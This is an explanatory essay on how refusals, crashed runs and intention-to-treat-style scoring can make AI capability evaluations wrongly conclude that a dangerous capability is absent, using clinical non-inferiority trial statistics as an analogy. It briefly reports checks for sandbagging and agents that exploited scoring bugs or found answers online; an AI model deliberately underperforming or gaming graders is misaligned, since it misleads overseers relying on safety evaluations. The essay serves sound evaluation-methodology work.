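# Do refusals, broken runs and intention-to-treat scoring make AI capabilities look absent?

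## How can a test show that an AI system lacks a capability?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results against a standard written beforehand. Most published scores support a positive conclusion, for example that a model can write working software. Some evaluations support a negative one, that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, and AI companies rely on such conclusions when they decide how to release a model and with which safeguards. Negative conclusions are harder to establish because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to ability. It may refuse the task, or the software around it may crash. Medical trials have a similar problem when some patients never take the drug being tested.

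Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research inside the company. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

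### Runs, refusals and faults

A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the instruction to the final score. Evaluators usually give a model several runs at each task because its output varies between runs. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's output, its tool calls and their results.

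Suppose a model is asked to find a security flaw in a program and use it to recover a hidden password. In one run the model tries several approaches and never finds the flaw. In another it refuses to help with hacking. In a third the test machine loses its network connection after two minutes. A scorer that checks only for the password gives all three runs a zero, and only the transcripts show that the causes were different.

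In a hard refusal, the model says outright that it will not do the task. In a soft refusal, it gradually stops trying or stops without explanation, which is much harder to tell from an ordinary failure. A broken run is one spoiled by a crash, a tool failure or a fault in the task environment. An invalid run is any run without a fair attempt at the task, whether the model refused or something broke.

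Developers do look for such runs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of what it called a lightweight check on an earlier model. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had a model grade them for refusals and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

### Why a failure to find something is weak evidence

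A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will still fail five runs out of five about one time in six (0.7 to the fifth power is 0.17). Five failures in five runs could therefore come from a model with no ability or from one with a worrying ability.

Statisticians face the same problem when a study finds no difference between two treatments. The usual significance test assumes that the treatments are equally effective and measures how surprising the data would be if they were. Data that are not surprising enough to reject this assumption do not directly support it. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, points out that the study may have been too small or too imprecise to detect a real difference.

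The two readings can differ widely, as they did in EARNEST, a trial of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, report that 64% of patients on the newer drug, raltegravir, had good control of the disease, against 60% on the standard drugs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 points in favour of the standard drugs to 10.7 points in favour of raltegravir. The investigators concluded that switching to raltegravir brought no advantage, even though the interval included the 10-point difference they had planned the trial around.

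### What an absence claim needs

An absence claim is the conclusion that a system's success rate on some class of tasks is too low to matter. No finite number of failures can establish that the rate is exactly zero, so an evaluator has to choose a margin, the highest success rate that still counts as too low to matter. The evaluator then has to show that the true rate is probably below that margin.

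Choosing the margin requires a judgment about conditions outside the test. A 10% success rate may be harmless if a task allows only one attempt, but 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Axelsson finds no rule of thumb that fits every clinical trial and asks researchers to publish their reasons for the margin they choose. They also have to choose it before they see the data, because an evaluator who chooses afterwards can always find a margin that the result satisfies.

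The test also needs an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the data. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, defines 95% confidence intervals as intervals that would contain the true value in about 95% of cases if the experiment were repeated many times. Similarly, one-sided 95% upper bounds would be at or above the true value in about 95% of repetitions. If the bound lies below the margin, the absence claim passes.

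Take an evaluation with 60 runs and no success, and a margin of 10%. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that all 60 fail is (1 − p)^60. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The bound is 4.9%, well under the margin, so the claim passes. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 60 runs only about once in 550 such evaluations.

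Ten runs without a success would be too few to support the claim, because they give a bound of 25.9%. It takes at least 29 straight failures to bring the bound under 10%. In an evaluation of 60 runs, one success raises the bound to 7.7%, which still supports the claim, but two raise it to 10.1%, just over the limit.

This calculation has to use exact binomial probabilities because there were zero successes. The textbook interval that Krishnamachari gives for large samples is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Sixty zeros have no spread, so their standard error is zero and the formula gives an upper bound of 0%, as if the test had proved the ability absent. The bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed data, fails in the same way because every sample drawn from 60 zeros contains only zeros.

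The 4.9% also depends on the assumption that the 60 runs are independent draws from the class of tasks in question. Krishnamachari warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were separate, and gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and claims a sample of a million. An evaluator who runs six tasks ten times each has a milder form of the same problem. The 60 runs may be informative about those six tasks, but for the wider class of tasks the sample size is closer to six.

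### A claim on which decisions rest

Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied its release on 22 September. The company deployed Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

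In the card's executive summary, Anthropic supports the CB-2 finding by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks before. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human expertise. This is expert judgment about patterns of failure rather than a success rate with a bound and a margin.

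Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". Anthropic used exercises with human experts and automated tests, including one on designing RNA sequences. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. The reviewers also suspect that the RNA test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours for the task, while the model had a two-hour budget for tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

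Comparing a model with its predecessor carries a risk that Axelsson, writing about clinical trials, calls "biocreep". If treatment B is nearly as good as A, and C is nearly as good as B, researchers may accept C as nearly as good as A, even though the two small losses together may exceed the margin. Similarly, each new AI model may be only modestly stronger than the last, but the total gain over enough models may be large.

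Anthropic presented a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that the teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it, which is a request for a margin. That seems a fair complaint, because a result of 15 days or 3 out of 10 cannot count as a pass or a fail until somebody sets a threshold.

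Teams in the same exercise reported significant operational issues, which Anthropic attributed to product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's capability. It is unclear how much these problems lowered the results, but such problems can make a capable model look weaker than it is.

### The counterpart in medicine

Clinical researchers also have to support claims that there is no important difference between treatments. A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than an acceptable margin. The new treatment may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, so doctors would accept a small loss of effectiveness. Researchers compute a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments and check whether its unfavourable end is within the margin.

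SECOND-LINE, another trial of raltegravir against the standard HIV drugs, had a margin of 12 percentage points. Treatment suppressed the virus in 82.6% of patients on raltegravir and 80.8% of those on the standard drugs. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, raltegravir was 4.7 points worse, which was within the margin, so the trial passed. Dunn and colleagues regard the 12 as arbitrary and would put much more emphasis on the 4.7, because readers can then judge for themselves whether a loss of that size matters. Likewise, a report on the 60 runs is more useful if it gives the 4.9% than if it states only that the claim passed.

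Patients do not always take the treatment that a trial assigns them. One of the two standard ways to handle this is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all participants in the group they were assigned to, even a patient in the drug group who never took a pill. This keeps the groups comparable, because assignment was random. But in a non-inferiority trial it can hide a real difference, because patients who do not take their assigned treatment make the two groups' results more similar.

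A per-protocol analysis covers only participants who followed the protocol. It comes closer to the effect of the treatment on people who actually receive it. However, participants who adhere may differ from those who do not, for example in how ill they are, and the comparison then loses the protection of random assignment. Dunn and colleagues add that the definition of following the protocol varies considerably between trials.

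An AI evaluator faces a similar choice over refusals and crashes. Scoring every run that started and counting the invalid ones as failures resembles intention-to-treat analysis, while scoring only the valid runs resembles per-protocol analysis. The calculation for the 60 runs counted every zero as a fair attempt that failed, so the 4.9% may not hold if many of those runs were never fair attempts.

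## Why can intention-to-treat analysis make a worse drug look as good as the standard one?

Under intention-to-treat analysis, the cure rate for a new drug can include people who took the standard drug instead. Suppose that the standard drug cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 68%, and the trial has a margin of 10 percentage points. The new drug is 12 points worse and ought to fail. Now suppose that a quarter of the patients in the new-drug group switch to the standard drug, perhaps because of side effects. If they are typical patients, the cure rate in the new-drug group becomes

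0.75 × 68% + 0.25 × 80% = 71%.

The expected deficit is now 9 points, which is inside the margin, even though the new drug works no better than before. Statisticians call this shrinking of the difference "dilution".

If a share s of the new-drug group switches, the expected deficit is 12 × (1 − s) points, which falls below 10 once more than one patient in six has switched. If the same share of each group takes the other group's drug, the expected deficit is 12 × (1 − 2s) points, which falls below 10 once more than one patient in twelve in each group has switched.

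### Why a larger trial does not help

Researchers often respond to doubts about a result by recruiting more patients, but here a larger trial makes the false conclusion more likely. The trial passes when the observed deficit is below 10 − 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the observed difference. With an expected deficit of 9 points, the probability of passing is

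Φ((10 − 9)/SE − 1.96),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With 500 patients in each group, the standard error is 2.7 points and the new drug has about a 6% chance of passing. That chance rises to 11% with 2,000 patients in each group, 21% with 5,000 and 65% with 20,000. If all patients took the drug they were assigned, the new drug would pass about 0.4% of the time with 500 patients in each group and almost never in a larger trial. Adding patients reduces random error, but the expected deficit stays at 9 points instead of returning to 12.

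### What patients take instead

The effect of non-adherence depends on which patients deviate and what they take. Suppose that half of all patients recover without any treatment. If a quarter of the new-drug group stops all treatment, that group's cure rate falls to 63.5% and the deficit grows to 16.5 points, which makes the new drug look worse than it is. If patients in the standard-drug group stop treatment instead, the deficit shrinks, because the new drug has a lower cure rate to match.

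| What a quarter of the patients do | Standard-drug group cured | New-drug group cured | Deficit of the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deviates | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| New-drug patients switch to the standard drug | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| Standard-drug patients switch to the new drug | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| Patients in both groups switch | 77% | 71% | 6 points |
| New-drug patients stop all treatment | 80% | 63.5% | 16.5 points |
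| Standard-drug patients stop all treatment | 72.5% | 68% | 4.5 points |
| Patients in both groups stop all treatment | 72.5% | 63.5% | 9 points |

Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, simulated these six patterns of deviation and twelve more. Their simulated trial compared five days of antibiotics for pneumonia with a course whose length the doctor chose. They assumed that treatment fails in 40% of patients on the standard course, set a margin of 10 percentage points and put 505 patients in each group. To measure errors, they made the new treatment exactly 10 points worse, so every pass was false. Under a sound analysis, the new treatment should pass about 2.5% of the time.

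The 18 patterns varied in who deviated, what they received instead and why they deviated. In six patterns, the reason did not affect the outcome, as when a patient stops taking a drug because of a mild rash. In the other twelve, the reason also affected the outcome, as disease severity does. Mo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each scenario, with adherence between 60% and 100%.

When patients switched to the other group's treatment, even 90% adherence raised the false pass rate of intention-to-treat analysis from 2.5% to as much as 10%. The formula above gives nearly the same answer. If 10% of each group switches, the 10-point deficit shrinks to 8 points, and a trial of this size passes about 9% of the time. A trial four times as large would pass about 25% of the time.

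*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020), a companion article for doctors, tabulates the direction of the error in all 18 patterns. Intention-to-treat analysis made a false pass more likely in 15 of them. In the other three, patients left the new treatment for something worse than either treatment in the trial, or for no treatment.

They also surveyed 100 non-inferiority trials published in five medical journals between January 2017 and May 2019. Intention-to-treat analysis was the sole primary analysis in 82, and 38 reported non-adherence in more than 10% of participants. Of the 95 trials that described what non-adherent patients did, 55 had patients who switched to the other group's treatment. Investigators concluded non-inferiority in 86 of the 100 trials. The survey doesn't show how many of those conclusions were wrong, but the conditions under which intention-to-treat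 analysis can dilute a difference between treatments were common.

Dilution also speeds up biocreep, in which small losses in effectiveness add up over successive treatments. Mo and colleagues simulated a chain of four treatments, each 10 points less effective than the last. If each had a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, all four would pass about four times in ten million. With 30% of patients in each group crossing over, the fourth treatment had a 7% chance of becoming the standard, despite being 40 points worse than the original.

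### What regulators advise

Regulators have long warned that dilution can lead to false claims of non-inferiority. *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis* (Bai, Komorowski and colleagues, 2021) cites ICH E9, the 1998 international guideline on statistics in drug trials, as one source of this warning. The guidelines agree less on what to do about dilution.

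According to Mo and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration warned against intention-to-treat analysis in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) but did not recommend an alternative. In 2000, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had given intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses equal importance and expected them to show similar results. The CONSORT group, which sets standards for reporting trials, advised researchers in 2012 to add an analysis other than intention-to-treat or use a hybrid of the two, but it did not specify how the hybrid should work. The EMA put a new draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, out for public consultation in November 2025.

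The usual remedy has been to run a per-protocol analysis alongside the intention-to-treat one and to trust the result if they agree. Advice varies with the kind of drug. Bai and colleagues report that, for antibiotic trials, the FDA recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis, while the EMA recommends both analyses as co-primary.

### Why per-protocol analysis can be worse

A per-protocol analysis leaves out the patients who switched. If the switchers in the example are typical patients, 68% of those who stay on the new drug recover, and the analysis correctly gives a deficit of 12 percentage points. But patients often switch for reasons related to how ill they are.

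Suppose that half of the patients have mild disease and half severe. The standard drug cures 95% of mild cases and 65% of severe ones, while the new drug cures 83% and 53%. The averages are still 80% and 68%. Now suppose that half of the severely ill patients in the new-drug group switch to the standard drug, so that a quarter of the group switches, as before. Two-thirds of the patients who remain have mild disease, so their cure rate is 73%, and the per-protocol analysis gives a deficit of only 7 points. The intention-to-treat analysis gives 9 points, which is closer to the true 12.

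If half of the mildly ill patients had switched instead, the per-protocol deficit would be 17 points. Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias, and it can make the deficit look either too large or too small. The intention-to-treat result is 9 points in both cases.

The table by Mo and colleagues shows the same split. In the twelve patterns where the reason for deviating also affected the outcome, per-protocol analysis made a false pass more likely in six and less likely in the other six. In five of the twelve, both intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis made a false pass more likely, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

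Mo and colleagues think this may have happened in a trial of patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial compared continuous medication with doses that doctors reduced when disease activity was low. In the dose-reduction group, 45 of 121 patients stayed on continuous medication because their disease was poorly controlled. In the continuous group, 9 of 59 had their dose reduced because they had little disease activity or could not tolerate the drug. A per-protocol analysis would tend to compare milder cases on reduced doses with more severe cases on continuous medication. In that analysis, the difference in major flare-ups was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −12 to 12, which met the non-inferiority margin of 20. The intention-to-treat analysis also met the margin, but the crossovers had made the two groups' treatments more alike.

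Both analyses can be wrong at once even when nobody switches drugs. *Assessing efficacy in non-inferiority trials with non-adherence to interventions* (Dodd, Carpenter and colleagues, 2024) simulated a tuberculosis trial in which patients missed doses of a four-month or a six-month treatment. The simulation was based on REMoxTB, a real trial with a margin of 6 points, and included 2,000 trials of 1,280 patients each per scenario. Intention-to-treat analysis was unbiased when adherence was similar in both groups.

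The errors appeared when adherence differed. In one scenario the new treatment was 6 points worse, but about 87% of its patients took every dose, against 72% on the standard treatment. Better adherence partly made up for the weaker drug. The new treatment was wrongly judged non-inferior 6.5% of the time under intention-to-treat analysis, and 7.7% of the time under a per-protocol analysis of patients who took at least 80% of their doses. When adherence was worse in the new-treatment group, these rates fell to 0.9% and 0.6%, but worse adherence also leads researchers to reject good treatments. With no true difference between the drugs, intention-to-treat analysis correctly showed non-inferiority in 73% of trials, although Dodd and colleagues had designed the trials to show it in 85%.

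The definition of adherence also mattered. When the per-protocol analysis included only patients who took every dose, it was biased in the opposite direction, with a false pass rate of 1.6% in the scenario with better adherence and 4.3% in the one with worse adherence. Researchers who set the adherence cut-off after seeing the data could therefore choose the direction of the bias.

### Correcting for who dropped out

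One correction, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who adhered but resemble those who did not. In the example, half of the severely ill patients left the new-drug group, so each one who remained counts twice. The cure rate then returns to 68% and the deficit to 12 points. In the tuberculosis simulations, weighting kept the false pass rate between 2.5% and 2.7% in the two scenarios with unequal adherence.

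The method works only if researchers know and have measured what led patients to deviate from their assigned treatment. If they never recorded disease severity, for example, they cannot tell which patients should count twice. Mo and colleagues found that adjusting for only some of the relevant characteristics reduced the bias without eliminating it. Instrumental variable methods avoid this requirement by using the random assignment. In the simplest case, they divide the diluted difference by the share of patients who complied. Mo and colleagues also found that these methods need much larger trials once adherence drops below 95%.

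TOPPS, a trial in patients with blood cancers, illustrates both the problem and the attempted corrections. It tested whether doctors could give platelet transfusions only after bleeding began, instead of whenever a patient's platelet count fell below a threshold. The main outcome was whether a patient had a significant bleed within 30 days. For the new policy to pass, the whole confidence interval for the increase in the share of patients who bled had to be below 15 percentage points. *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials* (Morgan, White and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intention-to-treat analysis found an increase of 8.4 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.7 to 15.2, so the policy narrowly failed. The per-protocol analysis found an increase of 4.5 points, with an interval from −3.0 to 12.0, so the policy passed.

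The per-protocol analysis was more lenient here than the intention-to-treat analysis, although it is usually recommended as the stricter check. Morgan and colleagues think confounding is the likely reason, because the per-protocol analysis excluded a much higher proportion of the patients who bled in the new-policy group than in the standard group.

They then reanalysed a secondary outcome, the number of days with bleeding. The new policy added 0.6 days in the intention-to-treat analysis and 0.4 in the per-protocol analysis. For a weighted analysis, they excluded each patient's data after the first departure from the assigned policy and based the weights partly on earlier bleeding. This gave an estimate of 0.7 added days, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.1. An instrumental variable method that used patient characteristics to predict adherence gave estimates from 1.2 fewer days to 3.9 more,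 depending on the characteristic. The weighted result suggests that the per-protocol analysis understated the harm, but it assumes that the researchers measured every relevant confounder, which the trial's data cannot confirm.

### What 154 antibiotic trials found

Bai and colleagues tested the usual view of the two analyses on 154 published antibiotic non-inferiority trials that reported both, with 164 comparisons between treatments. They called an analysis more conservative if the unfavourable end of its confidence interval was worse for the new drug. Intention-to-treat was more conservative in 92 comparisons (56%). Its median unfavourable limit was 7.5 points against the new drug, compared with 6.9 for per-protocol analysis.

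The two analyses led to the same conclusion in 143 comparisons. In another 12, the new drug passed only the per-protocol analysis, and in 7 it passed only the intention-to-treat analysis.

The estimated differences between drugs were about the same under both analyses. Intention-to-treat was more conservative because its confidence intervals were wider, with a median width of 13.3 points against 12.4, even though it includes more patients. The extra patients widened the intervals by bringing the success rate closer to 50%, where its variance, which is proportional to p(1 − p) for a success rate p, is largest. Treatment succeeded in a median of 89% of per-protocol patients but only 44% of those whom the per-protocol analysis excluded, partly because many trials counted missing results as failures. If a trial adds back the 14% of patients it had excluded, the overall success rate falls from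 89% to about 83%. The variance term then rises by 46% while the number of patients rises by only 16%, which makes the interval about 12% wider.

Bai and colleagues conclude that intention-to-treat should be a primary or co-primary analysis in antibiotic trials. Their results show that per-protocol analysis is not reliably stricter, but they are weaker evidence against dilution. Dilution shrinks a difference in proportion to its size, so it had little effect in these trials, where the median difference between the drugs was close to zero. The protection that wider intervals give also fades as trials get larger, whereas dilution does not. The review can't show which analysis came closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true difference in any of the trials.

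### Choosing the quantity to estimate

In the original example, the right answer can be either 9 or 12 points, depending on the question. A health service deciding which drug to offer first may want the 9-point figure, if a quarter of patients would also switch in ordinary care. A patient who intends to finish the course would rather have the 12-point figure.

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to an international guideline, describes how to define it before choosing an analysis. Researchers specify the treatments, the patients, the outcome and the measure that summarises the difference. They also decide how to handle intercurrent events, which are events after randomisation, such as switching drugs, that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists.

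The addendum describes five strategies for handling such events. Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers use each patient's outcome whether or not the patient switched, so the expected deficit in the example is 9 points. Intention-to-treat analysis usually estimates this quantity. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what would have happened if nobody had switched, which gives a deficit of 12 points. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. If every switch counts as a treatment failure, 51% of the new-drug group succeeds (0.75 × 68%), and the deficit is 29 points.

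Researchers who choose a while-on-treatment strategy use only what happened before the switch. With a principal stratum strategy, they compare the drugs only among a certain kind of patient, such as those who would have stayed on either drug. This differs from a per-protocol analysis, which includes everyone who stayed on the drug they were given, even if they would have abandoned the other one.

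A trial can use several strategies at once. In their tuberculosis study, Dodd and colleagues used a hypothetical strategy for missed doses, estimating the effect of the drugs if everyone took every dose. They used a composite strategy for changes or extensions of treatment, counting them as unfavourable outcomes.

### Events that happen only in the trial

Morgan and colleagues use this framework to argue that non-adherence does not by itself threaten a non-inferiority trial. If patients would also switch drugs in ordinary care, the option to switch is part of what doctors choose when they prescribe. The threat comes from events that happen in the trial but would not happen in practice. These can make the two groups more alike, so a finding of non-inferiority may be an artefact of the trial.

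Poor trial conduct causes some of these events, as when a doctor does not know that a patient is in the trial and gives the wrong treatment. Others are beyond the investigators' control, such as COVID-19 lockdowns that interrupted treatments patients would normally have received. Doctors may also hesitate to follow an unproven treatment plan but follow it readily once a trial has shown it to be safe. Some cancer trials let patients in the standard group switch to the new drug when their disease progresses, even where they could not get it outside the trial.

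If researchers can identify these events, Morgan and colleagues recommend a hypothetical strategy for them and a strategy based on clinical considerations for everything else. Often researchers can't identify them. In TOPPS, some doctors would have deviated from the transfusion policy in ordinary care too, and the data didn't show which deviations the trial had caused. For such cases Morgan and colleagues recommend two estimands, one that treats all the deviations as normal practice and one that treats them all as artefacts, and ideally the new treatment should pass under both.

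In their simulations, ignoring artefacts in just 10% of patients doubled or tripled the rate of false passes. They also describe a hypothetical transfusion trial whose planners expect about 10% of patients to deviate, half of them only because of the trial. The planners decide that this 5% is enough to require a pass on both estimands, and they enlarge the trial to make up for the extra uncertainty.

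Dodd and colleagues put more weight on the effect of full adherence. They point out that adherence is often better in trials than in ordinary care, so an intention-to-treat result may not carry over to places where people take their drugs differently. The effect under full adherence is easier to transfer and, they argue, likely to matter more to patients and health professionals. Morgan and colleagues partly agree. They write that if a new drug is non-inferior only because most patients switch to a better one, doctors may have no good reason to use it, even if patients would also switch outside the trial. In that case, they suggest a hypothetical strategy or a smaller non-inferiority margin.

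The distinction between artefacts and normal practice seems the better guide, because it ties the choice of estimand to the decision the trial should inform. The hypothetical estimand is still hard to calculate, because it depends on the cure rate the switchers would have had if they had stayed on the new drug, which nobody observed. That rate is 68% if the switchers are typical patients and 53% if they are all severely ill. A per-protocol analysis implicitly gives them the cure rate of the patients who stayed. If the switchers are the severely ill patients, those who stayed have a cure rate of 73%, so the analysis finds a deficit of only 7 points.

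## Does the same arithmetic hold for AI evaluations?

When an AI model refuses a task or its software crashes, nobody observes how the run would have ended otherwise. Clinical trials have a similar gap when patients switch drugs, and simple algebra shows how much such gaps can matter.

Let b be the share of runs that are invalid, and v the pass rate of the valid runs. Let g be the counterfactual pass rate, the share of invalid runs that would have succeeded without the refusal or fault. The success rate that the evaluator wants to know is

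p = (1 − b)v + bg.

An evaluator who scores invalid runs as failures reports (1 − b)v, which is too low by bg. An evaluator who drops them reports v, and the error is

v − p = b(v − g).

Scoring invalid runs as failures therefore cannot overstate the success rate. Dropping them overstates it if they would have succeeded less often than the valid runs, and understates it if more often.

Suppose that 40 of 100 runs are invalid and that 18 of the other 60 succeed, so v is 30%. The evaluator reports 18% under one rule and 30% under the other. The errors depend on g:

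| Counterfactual pass rate g | True success rate | Error from scoring invalid runs as failures | Error from dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | none | +12 points |
| 10% | 22% | −4 points | +8 points |
| 30% | 30% | −12 points | none |
| 60% | 42% | −24 points | −12 points |
| 100% | 58% | −40 points | −28 points |

Dropping comes closer to the truth whenever g is more than half of v, which here means above 15%. Since g is unknown, the choice between the rules depends on whether the evaluator believes g is above or below 15%.

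Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who do not respond. *Role of survey response rates on valid inference* (Marino and Pagano, 2018) applies it to national HIV surveys in Africa, where some people have no test result. Marino and Pagano point out that ignoring these people cannot cause an error larger than their share of the population. Likewise, if an AI model's score counts invalid runs as failures, its true success rate can be at most b higher than that score.

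That limit is tight when few runs are lost and useless when most are. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested AI models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, with three runs per challenge, and scored refusals and connection errors as failures. MiniMax M3 scored 76.5% and lost 6 of its 117 runs to errors on the model provider's side, so its success rate without them would have been at most 81.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing in 106 runs, so its success rate without refusals could have been anywhere from 9.4% to 100%.

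The formula also assumes that the evaluator scored the valid runs correctly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists refusals, tool errors and grading faults among the reasons a model scores below its true ability. It also describes agents that found the answers online or exploited bugs in the scoring code, which makes v too high. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, so a plausible total score doesn't show that the individual runs were sound.

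A score that counts refusals as failures can still be the right measure of how useful a model is, because work that the model refuses to do is of no use to the user. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's utility as its proficiency multiplied by one minus its refusal rate. It measures proficiency on 20 challenges at a local test address, and refusals on challenges that appear to be at a live web address. Utility therefore contains the factor (1 − b), but proficiency is also available separately. Multiplying the two averages assumes that refusals are unrelated to ability. If an agent can solve half of the challenges and refuses half, its utility is 25%, but the share that it would both accept and solve could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

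Clinical researchers make a similar choice when they count patients with missing results as non-responders, which sets g to zero in the notation above. *Imputation strategies when a continuous outcome is to be dichotomized*, a simulation study of this practice, calls it a strong assumption and notes that the result can be read as a composite of response and dropout.

### Sixty runs with 40 refusals

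The earlier evaluation, with 60 runs, no success and a margin of 10%, passed with an upper bound of 4.9%. Suppose that the transcripts now show refusals in 40 of the runs. Only 20 were fair attempts, and the bound becomes

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The bound of 13.9% is above the 10% margin, so the claim fails. The score is 0% whether the evaluator drops the refusals or counts them as failures, so readers can't detect the problem from the score alone. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 20 fair attempts about one time in eight, compared with one time in 550 for 60 attempts. The claim would have held with up to 31 refusals, because the bound is still under 10% with 29 failures.

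The new bound applies to the whole evaluation only if the valid runs represent the rest. Without that assumption, the 20 failures limit the success rate in the third of runs that went ahead, and the other two-thirds contribute whatever g turns out to be. If the share of refusals is taken as fixed, the bound on the overall rate is

(1/3) × 13.9% + (2/3) × g = 4.6% + (2/3) × g.

The claim passes only if g is below about 8%. The 20 fair attempts are too few to establish a rate that low, even for runs in which the model cooperates. If g were 30%, the bound would be about 25%.

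Data can partly show whether valid runs represent the rest. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 203 life-science tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed only 108 of the 181 tasks on checking data and verifying analyses. To see whether the missing tasks were harder, Huang and colleagues measured difficulty from the scores of eight other models, on a scale from 0 (all had full marks) to 1 (none scored anything). Difficulty averaged 0.31 for the refused tasks and 0.26 for the completed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

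The refused tasks differed from the others much more clearly in subject than in difficulty. Fable refused all ten data-checking tasks on protein stability, which were easy for the other models, but completed all four tasks on one method of linking genes to traits, which were hard for them. Huang and colleagues warn that the non-significant difference in difficulty does not mean the tasks are missing at random, and they decline to fill the gaps with Fable's average on the other tasks.

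That caution also seems right for claims that a capability is absent. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse the tasks that look most harmful and attempt the milder ones. Even a large number of valid runs would then provide little evidence about the refused tasks, which are the ones that matter most to the claim.

### Comparing two models

Some absence claims are about a difference, for example that a new model is not much stronger than its predecessor. Suppose that the older model would succeed in 30% of runs and the newer one in 50%. If both refuse in a share b of runs, and each model's refused runs would have succeeded at that model's usual rate, scoring refusals as failures gives a difference of

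(1 − b) × 50% − (1 − b) × 30% = (1 − b) × 20 points.

This is dilution in the clinical sense. It shrinks the measured effect by the same factor as in the drug example when an equal share of both groups stops all treatment.

If only the newer model refuses, the difference is

(1 − b) × 50% − 30% = 20 points − b × 50 points.

Here the error shifts the difference instead of shrinking it proportionally. The difference reaches zero when b is 40% and is negative above that. More generally, the newer model looks weaker than the older one once b exceeds 1 − p₁/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the older and newer models.

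| Refused runs | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 40% of each model's runs | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| 40% of the newer model's runs | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 60% of the newer model's runs | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| 40% of the older model's runs | 18% | 50% | 32 points |

Suppose the evaluator had set a margin of 15 points for the gain. The newer model's true gain is 20 points, but refusals in 40% of both models' runs reduce the expected measured gain to 12. As in a drug trial, a larger sample makes the evaluator more likely to conclude wrongly that the gain is below the margin. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval would fall below 15 points about 11% of the time with 200 independent runs per model, and about 61% of the time with 2,000.

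Kassianik and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on Cybench before and after their account passed an OpenAI verification check, and the models' ranking reversed. In the first test, Luna solved 79.5%, Terra 65.8% and Sol 9.4%, with refusals in 10, 39 and 106 of 117 runs respectively. In the second, Sol solved 87.2%, Terra 85.5% and Luna 72.6%.

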